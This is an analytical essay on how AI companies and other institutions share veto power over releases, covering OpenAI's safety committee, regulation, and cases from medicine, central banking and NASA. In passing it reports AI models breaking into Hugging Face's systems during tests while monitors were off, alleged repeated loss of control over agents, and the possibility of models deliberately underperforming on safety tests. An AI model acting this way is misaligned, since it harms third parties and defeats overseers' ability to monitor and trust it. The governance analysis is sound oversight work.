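Suppose the staff are informed 90% of the time and α is 70%. The table compares a committee that learns the truth in 20% of cases with one that learns it in 60%.

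| Out of 100 decisions | Committee informed 20% of the time | Committee informed 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| An informed committee chooses | 20 | 60 |
| The committee accepts the staff's choice unchecked | 72 | 36 |
| Nothing goes ahead | 8 | 4 |
| The committee overrules a staff proposal | 5 | 16 |
| A plan passes that an informed committee would have replaced | 22 | 11 |

Both committees have the same formal authority. The first overrules the staff only five times, even though the two sides prefer different plans in 27 cases, because the committee usually can't tell when they disagree.

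More scrutiny gives staff less reason to investigate, because they expect the committee to overrule them more often. In this example, the committee still gains from being better informed unless the staff's chance of being informed falls from 90% to below about 37%. Aghion and Tirole also note that when everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, closer monitoring improves behaviour instead. Checking whether a team ran a required test is monitoring of this kind, but working out which safeguards would make a new model safe depends more on the team's initiative.

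The model assumes that informed staff never recommend a plan that would harm the committee, so the committee can sensibly approve plans without checking them. That assumption fails when a proposed AI system is dangerous. If 10% of proposed systems are unsafe and a committee knows nothing about the one before it, approval makes sense only if a mistaken approval is less than nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Above that ratio, the committee should refuse every system, which a company is unlikely to tolerate for long.

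Aghion and Tirole describe a better option for such a committee, which is to withhold approval until the staff produce evidence that rules out the harmful plan. The requests for more data by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) fit this description. The method works only with evidence the recipient can verify, which economists call hard information. A test showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is softer evidence if the model can deliberately underperform without being detected.

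### Who examines the evidence for the committee

The SSC's part-time members can demand reports, but the committee has no publicly known staff to examine them. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it would give the nonprofit the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with this promise in September 2026. The support agreement is not public, and the nonprofit's known hires worked on grants and general operations.

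Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, was asked during Elon Musk's lawsuit whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer is partly reasonable, because the SSC doesn't need its own research laboratory. But a committee that can stop the company needs somebody who can tell when the company's research is wrong.

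The committee has since gained an expert, Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and remains a senior adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The SSC therefore has at least one member able and inclined to question a technical report.

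In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on those tests. Executives cannot brief a committee on what they have missed, so the committee needs some influence over what the company monitors, as well as expertise.

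Whoever writes the reports has much of the real authority. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks until, according to the Financial Times, the company disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams, with separate leaders for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for these areas all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports both accounts and notes that nobody disputes the division of work by subject.

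TNW also gives the case for such a change, which is that warnings can get stuck in a central risk team and that specialists who work beside the engineers may understand a model better. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the staff become better informed, but their preferences may move closer to those of the product teams. A committee that relies on staff advice gains only if the first effect outweighs the second. If *e* rises from 90% to 95%, the committee is worse off once α falls from 70% to below about 66%. The gain in knowledge offsets only a small loss of independence, at least where the staff were already well informed.

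### Who appoints and removes the veto holder

OpenAI's nonprofit and the company it oversees have largely the same directors. The nonprofit's board has 11 directors, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring. Nine of those directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. Christiano's appointment met a condition set by the attorneys general, who had given OpenAI a year to find a second director without a seat on the company's board.

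If the four people named to the SSC in 2024 all still serve, Christiano is the fifth member, and a full committee can no longer tie on a yes-or-no vote. But the three members who sit on both boards form a majority, so under simple majority rule they could release a model over the objections of both independent members. They would have to set aside shareholders' interests, which is hard for directors who spend the rest of the meeting on revenue.

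Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* lists Adam D'Angelo, one of the four original SSC members, among the shareholders of Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. *Not For Private Gain* notes that two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties make a close vote harder for outsiders to trust, though they don't show that anyone has voted for a release to make money.

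The nonprofit has a financial interest of its own. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect the average growth needed, about 17% a year, so the warrant gives much less reason to oppose a single short halt than to oppose years of caution.

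The nonprofit also gains power from appointments, because it alone chooses the company's directors and it can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares at the restructuring. If votes were proportional to shares, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote together to remove a director the nonprofit wanted to keep.

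Such rights can have little effect in practice. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Their right to do so was not in serious doubt, but more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats.

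Aghion and Tirole's idea of contingent delegation helps to explain the result. An agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can intervene later, though intervening does some harm of its own. A sensible principal then intervenes only when letting the agent continue would do more harm. OpenAI nearly lost its workforce when the directors dismissed a popular chief executive, so they could hardly have used that power over a single disputed release. The SSC's power to halt one model is narrower but probably more useful, because it is much less disruptive to use. The committee would still need employees and investors to accept its decision, and the events of 2023 give its members reason to wonder whether those groups would.

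### Protection for people who object

A committee often can't act on a problem until somebody reports it. Suppose three employees know about a flaw and each has a 50% chance of raising it. The committee hears about it 87.5% of the time. If fear reduces each person's chance to 20%, the committee hears about it only 49% of the time, even though its formal powers haven't changed.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on 1 October 2026. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

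The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. The researchers' letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

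Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule more eagerly against people who cause trouble. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle this, though it has a fair reason to keep some of it private.

The effect on other employees depends more on whether they can tell what is allowed than on who is right. Employees who know which disclosure led to the dismissals can avoid repeating it and keep talking to outside evaluators, but those who know only that three colleagues lost their jobs after such contacts may stop talking to evaluators altogether. The researchers warned in their letter that this was already happening. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and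 the Mission Advisory Council. It is unclear whether the SSC's authority over "safety and security" covers the dismissal of people who supply its evidence.

Aghion and Tirole also found that, even when nobody fears dismissal, a subordinate may hold back information because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule them. In the model, subordinates share what they know only if they expect to do better under the superior's choice than by relying on their own chance of getting their way. A product team that expects the committee to share its goals will therefore be more open than one that expects opposition. An independent committee is the most useful check on a team, but the team may also hide the most from it.

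### Resignation and publicity

Advisers can still resign and explain why if a company rejects their advice. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers for police use. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

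By the measures of voting power, the board had no control over the plan, and its eight votes did not stop the announcement. The public resignations appear to have had more effect, though Axon also faced wider criticism. But members can resign only once, and they then lose access to the company's next proposal. A threat to resign is also most credible from people with other careers. An employee who resigns from an internal panel may also give up a salary and shares.

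Publicity can also destroy a review body, and people without a vote on it can have more influence over its future than its members do. Google announced an eight-member external council on AI ethics in March 2019. More than 2,000 employees, none of whom had a vote on the council, signed a petition against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council about nine days after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything.

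Meta protected its Oversight Board's budget and its members' jobs, which Axon and Google did not do for their boards. It put an initial $130 million into a trust that pays for the board, and the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for an unwelcome decision. The charter also commits Meta to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. But the board's wider policy recommendations do not bind Meta, and restoring or removing a post costs the company little. No AI company has given an outside board the same binding power over the release of its main product, where a single refusal could cost far more than $130 million.

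### Vetoes that nobody uses

A rarely used veto may still be effective. In the agenda-setter model, a proposer who knows what the reviewer will refuse doesn't ask for it. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior who deals repeatedly with the same subordinates may benefit from a reputation for intervening only in important matters. The SSC formally requested few delays, but on this view that isn't a sign of weakness, especially as its questions caused other delays. A team once delayed two weeks by a question will probably have the answer ready next time.

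How well a veto deters flawed proposals depends on the panel's chance of detecting the flaws. Suppose a product team knows that its draft proposal contains a serious flaw. Fixing it would take two weeks, while a refusal would delay the project by ten. A team that cares only about time will fix the flaw if the panel has more than a 20% chance of finding it.

| Panel | Chance of finding a flaw | Flaws fixed in advance | Vetoes | Flawed systems released |
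|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 10% | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Idle | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The strong panel and the idle one have identical veto records, and the weak panel looks the most active. Real teams misjudge panels and overlook flaws, so a strong panel would also block something occasionally, but a count of vetoes still cannot distinguish it from an idle one.

To tell the strong panel from the idle one, a company could keep each team's first draft and compare it with the version the panel approved. It could also record the panel's questions and how long each answer took. These records would show 20 corrected proposals for the strong panel and none for the idle one. Changes made in anticipation of a review would appear in the team's earlier planning documents. A company could also test its panel by submitting a proposal with a deliberate flaw, much as airport authorities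 send undercover testers through security checks.

Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to publish some of this information in the annual report that the restructuring agreements require. The requested disclosures cover when and how the SSC used its authority, what money, staff and access to technology it has, and how the company told it about safety incidents. They would show whether the SSC had the means to find a flaw, though only the drafts would show whether teams changed their plans because of it. Christiano has endorsed the general principle, writing that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

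### Enforcement by courts and regulators

If a company ignores its own panel, an outside authority may be able to enforce the rule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers and may not retaliate against those who do.

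SB 53 lets each company choose who decides, so a framework that gives the chief executive the only vote can comply as well as one with a mutual veto. The law also makes companies' promises enforceable, which unfortunately gives them a reason to promise less.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. TNW reports that OpenAI's annual revenue has passed $40 billion, which is about $1 million every 13 minutes. The fine alone would not deter such a company from launching a valuable model, but a public finding that it had broken the law might. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including those on the danger of losing control of a model.

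The state can also use older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance through the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. It alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during tests. The suit also names as a defendant the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee OpenAI's safety. The complaint quotes a warning about catastrophic loss of control that appears word for word in Christiano's statement on joining the SSC.

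A court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which is stronger than a fine. But the attorney general faces the same difficulty as an understaffed committee, because a legal right to evidence gives an investigator no real authority until the evidence arrives. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

Not For Private Gain argues that the 2025 agreements would also let the attorneys general intervene if the SSC failed, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release. This might help a committee member who wants to object, because approving the model would also carry a legal risk. The threat of intervention would be weaker if the committee made an honest mistake, because a court would hesitate to replace the directors' judgment with its own.

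The European Union's Code of Practice covers a company's internal organisation in more detail. Its signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and independently checking severe risks, and to give the people responsible enough resources. They also commit to a culture in which staff can raise concerns without retaliation. These provisions address three of the weaknesses at OpenAI, although companies and regulators could disagree about what counts as enough resources.

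The EU's AI Act, which backs the voluntary code, lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission's power resembles a veto used after launch. The Commission can end the sale of a dangerous model in Europe, but it cannot undo earlier harm or stop a model that a company uses only internally outside Europe.

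The White House accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Auditors could still usefully start by checking whether the required reviews took place and whether executives followed their panels' advice.

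### Whether an outsider should be able to block a release

OpenAI and Anthropic both want more outside scrutiny, but their proposals give outsiders different powers. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. In November the company announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors supply evidence and can embarrass the company by publishing it, but giving them a veto would be a much larger step.

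Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving government the power to block risky training in his November 2026 plan for legislation. The plan also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would cover harm that occurs before any release decision, as in the Hugging Face attack, but the government would have to judge a model before anyone could test it.

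An outside veto can be justified even if officials are no wiser than a company's staff, because the company loses the revenue from a mistaken refusal while other people suffer much of the harm from a mistaken approval. Suppose the panel of five from the earlier examples decides by majority on independent evidence, and an equally accurate government reviewer can block what it approves. If 10% of systems are unsafe, the extra veto is worthwhile when a mistaken approval is more than about 37 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. If the ratio for society is 40, the veto is worthwhile, but a company that bears half the damage might put the ratio at 20 and oppose it. The gap narrows if users also lose a lot from mistaken refusals, because the company's revenue only partly reflects those losses.

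The government would need its own evidence. When the five panel members all rely on the shared test report from the earlier examples, they approve 11.3% of unsafe systems. A government reviewer would cut that to 2.3% using separate tests, but only to 8.8% using the same report, in which case the public might feel safer than it was. Embedded assessors and a government veto therefore work better together than either does alone, provided the assessors can send their findings to the government without the company's permission.

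David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic can more easily afford lawyers and evaluators, and withstand a 90-day wait, than a new competitor can. It is weaker against a rule that applies only to the most capable models, since a company able to train one already has enormous resources. The plan would also slow Anthropic. The effect on small companies depends largely on who would set the threshold and how often they would revise it, because a fixed limit would cover more of these companies as advanced models became cheaper to build.

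## What votes in medicine, central banking and spaceflight show

Research ethics boards, drug regulators, central banks and NASA have all had to decide whether something should go ahead, often with one person or body holding a special power such as a veto or tie-breaking vote. Unlike AI companies, they leave records of who objected and what happened next. These records are the best available test of the voting models, although none of these bodies closely resembles a release panel at an AI company.

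### A veto over research on people

In the United States, a research ethics board reviews studies on human subjects before they start. *Review by Institution*, section 46.112 of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the board a veto that officials of the hospital or university cannot override, though they may refuse a study that the board has approved. A nearly identical rule, still in force in June 2026 according to the eCFR's *Review by institution*, covers research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

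A study therefore needs two approvals, much as a Risk Report at Anthropic does. But the ethics board's veto comes from federal law, so the head of a hospital cannot abolish it by changing hospital policy.

Most boards that we have figures for rarely refuse anything. The table draws on *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* for an Italian committee, *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* for an army board, and *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*.

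| Board | Proposals | Refused | Changes requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian committee, 2014–2018 | 822 | 20 (2.4%) | 45.5% |
| Israeli military board, 2013–2015 | 329 | 19 (5.8%) | 44% of those approved |
| Kyrgyz committee, 2018–2022 | 138 | 0 | 43% |

A Thai committee described in *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* rejected 2% of clinical studies and 1% of other studies, and asked for revisions to nearly all the remainder. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* covers 976 protocols that 25 committees approved in 1994, only 31% of them without changes. By contrast, the board in *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* did not approve 56 of 221 proposals over five years, about a quarter.

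The agenda-setter model predicted that a veto would work mostly by changing proposals, and the records support this. But in the model, the proposer works out beforehand what the reviewer will accept. Real researchers evidently can't, since boards send back almost half of the proposals they see.

In the error model, a panel of five with one veto blocked 22% of safe systems. Few of these boards refuse close to that share of all proposals, safe or not. Reviewers in the model could only vote yes or no, while an ethics board with a doubt can ask for a clearer consent form. A release panel that can only approve or refuse would probably refuse more often than these boards do.

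How low a refusal rate looks also depends on whether the count includes proposals stopped before they reach the board. Staff who prepare proposals for the Israeli army's board stopped 13 proposals as unfit before the board saw them. Counting those raises the refusals from 19 to 32. None of these figures shows whether the boards refused the right studies, because nobody ran the studies they refused.

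### The same study before several boards

England's Health Research Authority has tested its ethics committees by sending one study to many of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyses two of these exercises and a "mystery shopper" trial, in which researchers put a real study of blood transfusion in premature babies before 12 committees that did not know they were being compared.

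| Study | Committees | Approved, or open to approval after changes | Refused | Chance that two random committees disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 | 6 | 51% |
| Safer sleep boxes for newborns | 20 | 15 | 5 | 39% |
| Transfusion in premature babies | 12 | 9 | 3 | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the counts. Two independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time would disagree on 32% of cases. Whole committees reading the same papers disagreed more often than that, and on the herbal study they agreed about as often as two coin tosses would. These were unusually contentious studies, though, and in the first two exercises the committees could not question the researchers. In the transfusion trial, where they could, ten of the 12 committees asked for written answers, and eight of those ten then approved.

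The reasons varied even more than the verdicts. Trace and Kolstoe sorted each committee's comments into themes and calculated what share of them more than half the committees had also raised. The average share was 23% for the herbal study, 35% for the sleep boxes and 32% for the transfusions. Most of what one committee raises would not occur to most of the others, which helps explain why researchers fail to anticipate objections.

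These cases count against the shared-report model's assumption that people who read the same evidence will mostly reach the same view. The assumption fails partly because some of the disagreements were not about facts. More data about transfusions would not have changed the minds of the three committees that refused the transfusion study, because they all objected to opt-out consent, in which babies are enrolled unless their parents refuse. Two of them thought opt-out consent was wrong for any randomised trial.

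Inconsistency matters more when a proposal has to pass several boards. A study that needed approval from three of the 12 transfusion committees, picked at random, would have got it only 38% of the time. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a study of the genetics of sepsis in which centres in three countries got inconsistent decisions, and one country did not let any of its citizens take part. Approval may instead be too easy to get if the proposer needs only one board's approval and can choose the board.

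### Advice the FDA can reject

The FDA decides which medicines may be sold in the United States. It can first ask a committee of outside experts to vote in public, but the vote does not bind it. Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the committee has no formal power over the decisions it advises on.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compares 298 committee votes held from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later decisions. The FDA followed the committee in 88% of cases. Among new drugs, it approved 142 of the 147 that the committee had voted for and 20 of the 60 that the committee had voted against.

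Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. The FDA approved 78% of these new drugs and the committees backed 71%, so they would have agreed on 62% even if their decisions had been independent. The rest could have arisen because the experts persuaded the agency or because both had read the same trial results. Daval and colleagues point out that the FDA could also have arranged the committee to favour the decision it wanted.

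Findings differ on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers when it goes against them. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and reports that the agency went against 22% of recommendations. In three-quarters of those cases, it was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues found that the agency was more lenient.

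Most of the conflict comes from measuring outcomes at different dates. Daval and colleagues' figures show that one year after the vote, the FDA had not approved 22 new drugs that the committees supported and had approved 8 that they opposed. The FDA was therefore stricter than the committees in 73% of these disagreements, almost the same share as in the earlier study. By November 2022, the FDA had approved many of the delayed drugs, leaving 5 supported drugs unapproved. It had also approved more of the drugs that the committees opposed, some after new evidence, bringing that total to 20.

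At the FDA, an unfavourable committee vote worked more like a long delay than a veto. Among drugs that the agency eventually approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Measures of voting power don't capture this delay because they record only whether a vote changes the final outcome. A 700-day delay would amount to a refusal for an AI model that rivals will overtake within months.

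The 2019 study also found that the FDA departed from its advisers more often when they were divided. Volanesorsen, a drug that never won approval, had its committee's support by 12 votes to 8. The FDA was probably right not to treat this narrow majority as very strong evidence, because all 20 members had studied the same trials. Departing from the majority would be a mistake in the simplest jury model, which assumes that members judge independently. If each member were right 80% of the time, a four-vote margin would favour approval by 256 to 1.

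Ties test the same point more cleanly. Committees in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* had a median of 15 members. If about half of such committees have an even number of voters, the coin-toss model predicts ties in roughly 10% of meetings. The model in which members share a leaning that varies from case to case predicts about 3%. The actual figures were 3 ties in 88 meetings (3.4%) and, in Daval and colleagues' larger sample, 4 ties in 219 votes on new drugs (1.8%). The shared-leaning model did well, while the coin-toss model overestimated ties by a factor of about three or more.

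The FDA also chooses which drugs its advisers see. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, 59% of the drugs the agency approved in 2011 had gone to a committee first, compared with 6% of those it approved in 2021. The National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* reports that the agency held 14 committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 the year before. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that George Tidmarsh, then the agency's head of drugs, argued that meetings on individual drugs were useful mainly for letting the public see how the FDA worked. Meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

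BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which the FDA rejected its advisers' view in 3 of 7 cases that year, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024. Seven cases are too few to establish a change, since three or more rejections would still happen about 9% of the time at the old rate. The fall in the number of meetings is much better evidence that the advisers have lost influence. The rate of agreement doesn't capture this fall because it leaves out every drug the committees never reviewed.

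### The votes on aducanumab

The best-known clash between the FDA and its advisers concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because they looked likely to fail in an interim analysis, then announced six months later that one of them, EMERGE, had succeeded. Patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. Patients in the other trial, ENGAGE, did not benefit.

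Eleven members of an FDA advisory committee voted on aducanumab in November 2020. The FDA had written the questions and, as its *Draft Questions* (2020) shows, allowed "uncertain" as an answer. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* (2020) gives the results.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed on its own, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
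| Does a small early trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process, such as amyloid? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the results, can EMERGE serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, using accelerated approval, which allows the agency to rely on a stand-in measure if it is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure here was the removal of amyloid. Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision to the committee's chair in a memo, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021). He conceded that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval at its meeting.

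The FDA could therefore approve the drug without contradicting any answer in the table. It relied on the only subject on which more than one member had voted yes, and on its own answer to a question it had never put to a vote, whether less amyloid means slower decline. The bargaining model leaves out this kind of agenda control, in which the decider chooses the question, receives an unwelcome answer and then decides on other grounds. An AI company could do the same by asking its panel whether a model's safeguards meet the written standard and, if the panel says no, releasing the model as a limited research preview, an option the panel had not considered.

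The advisers' objections still had consequences. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) reports that three members resigned and that an 18-month congressional investigation found an approval process "rife with irregularities". Several large health systems declined to offer the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and denied that safety or effectiveness was the reason, according to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

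Medicare had no say in the FDA's decision, but its refusal to pay did more to keep the drug from patients than the committee's votes had. Large customers could similarly limit the use of an AI system by declining to buy it, but not if its developer uses it only internally.

### The Bank of England's casting vote

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, has nine members. Each has one vote, and at least six must attend. The governor chairs the committee and by law has a second vote if there is a tie.

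When all nine members vote on two options, a tie is impossible, and the governor, like every other member, is decisive in 27% of voting patterns. If one other member is absent, the governor's tie-breaking vote is decisive in more cases, so the governor is decisive in 55% of patterns and each remaining colleague in 23%.

Bank of England governors are rarely outvoted on its Monetary Policy Committee. Central Banking's *King outvoted over rates increase again* records that Mervyn King's 5–4 defeat in June 2007 was only the second for a governor since the committee began work in 1997. By June 2012, King had lost four times, according to domain-b's *Bank of England votes 5-4 against more stimulus* (2012). RTTNews reported that the committee then rejected his calls for more bond purchases at every meeting from February 2013 until he left that June, and The Guardian's *Mervyn King apparently outvoted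 for fifth and final time* (2013) counted the last of these defeats as the fifth. That makes about nine defeats in ten years of monthly meetings, and the five in 2013 were all part of one disagreement over bond purchases.

If each member had voted by coin toss, King would have been in the minority at about 44 of 120 meetings. The shared-leaning model predicts 27. Both models overstate how often he lost because they treat him as an ordinary member, although he was the governor. Colleagues may have deferred to him, or he may have changed his vote when he saw that he was going to lose.

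The committee's make-up suggests one way deference could work. Five of the nine members, including the governor, are Bank officials. While Mark Carney was governor, Babypips noted that none of the key internal members had opposed the governor on interest rates since 2011. If the other four officials always vote with the governor, the governor decides every outcome and has more power than any casting vote would give, even though the rules give each of the four outsiders an equal vote.

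Research on the US Federal Open Market Committee supports the same conclusion. The committee's chair has one of 12 votes. Using records of its discussions, the economists Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea estimated that Arthur Burns, chair for most of the 1970s, had close to half of the total weight in its decisions. It is hard to tell from such estimates whether a chair led the committee or proposed what its members already wanted.

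In August 2025, however, deference was not enough to give the Governor of the Bank of England a majority on the first vote. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2025) records that Governor Andrew Bailey proposed cutting the rate from 4.25% to 4%. Four of the nine members, including Bailey, voted for the proposal, four preferred no change, and Alan Taylor wanted a cut to 3.75%. Bailey then asked the committee to choose between 4% and 4.25%, Taylor backed the smaller cut, and it passed by 5 votes to 4. This was the first time the committee had held two votes, according to Business Day's *Bank of England cuts rate to 4% in 5-4 vote* (2025).

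The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee needed a second vote to cut interest rates by 25 basis points. The governor won with the support of two external members. Robinson's *Fractured MPC Delivers 25 bps Cut On 2nd Vote* notes that the minority included the chief economist and the deputy governor for monetary policy. Central Banking's *Britain’s ‘knife-edged’ economy is dividing BoE rate-setters* adds that the committee had not outvoted both since 2007.

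Analysts at the news service MNI (2025) thought Bailey could have used his position to settle the first vote. That depends on what counts as a tie. If the committee was choosing among three options, two of them had tied on four votes each, and settling the tie would have led to a cut. If it was voting only on Bailey's proposal, the proposal had failed with four votes out of nine, and there would have been no change without another vote.

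A simple theory correctly predicts the final result. When options lie on a scale and members prefer those closer to their own ideal, the middle member's choice should beat any other in a head-to-head vote. The median of the nine members' preferred rates was 4%. Nobody ranked the middle option last, so the chair's paradox did not arise.

A release panel could easily split the same way, with four members for a limited release, four for holding the system and one for a full release. If a release needs a majority and the rules allow only one vote, the system stays unreleased even though five of the nine prefer a limited release to none. The rules should therefore provide for a second vote and specify which two options go into it, because whoever chooses them has some control over the result.

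The committee voted 5–4 again in November 2025, and Continuum Economics called Bailey the effective swing voter. Formally, all five members of the majority were decisive, since any of them could have reversed the result. Bailey got the label only because observers thought he was the most likely to change his mind; the voting rules alone would not identify him. A year later the committee voted 8–1 to raise the rate, having previously voted 6–3 against a rise (Popowicz, 2026, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*). At least five votes had moved the same way, as one would expect of people who respond to the same news.

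### A launch over two objections

When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, foam from its fuel tank damaged its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident found that NASA's engineers depended too much on the managers responsible for schedules and budgets. It recommended an independent technical authority, with separate funding and the sole power to grant exceptions to technical requirements. NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer.

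The arrangement was tested in June 2006, before the second flight after the accident. Foam could still break off the ice-frost ramps on the shuttle Discovery's fuel tank. Chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both voted "no-go" at the flight readiness review, as Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*. They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. According to Spaceflight Now, no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally classified as an "unacceptable risk".

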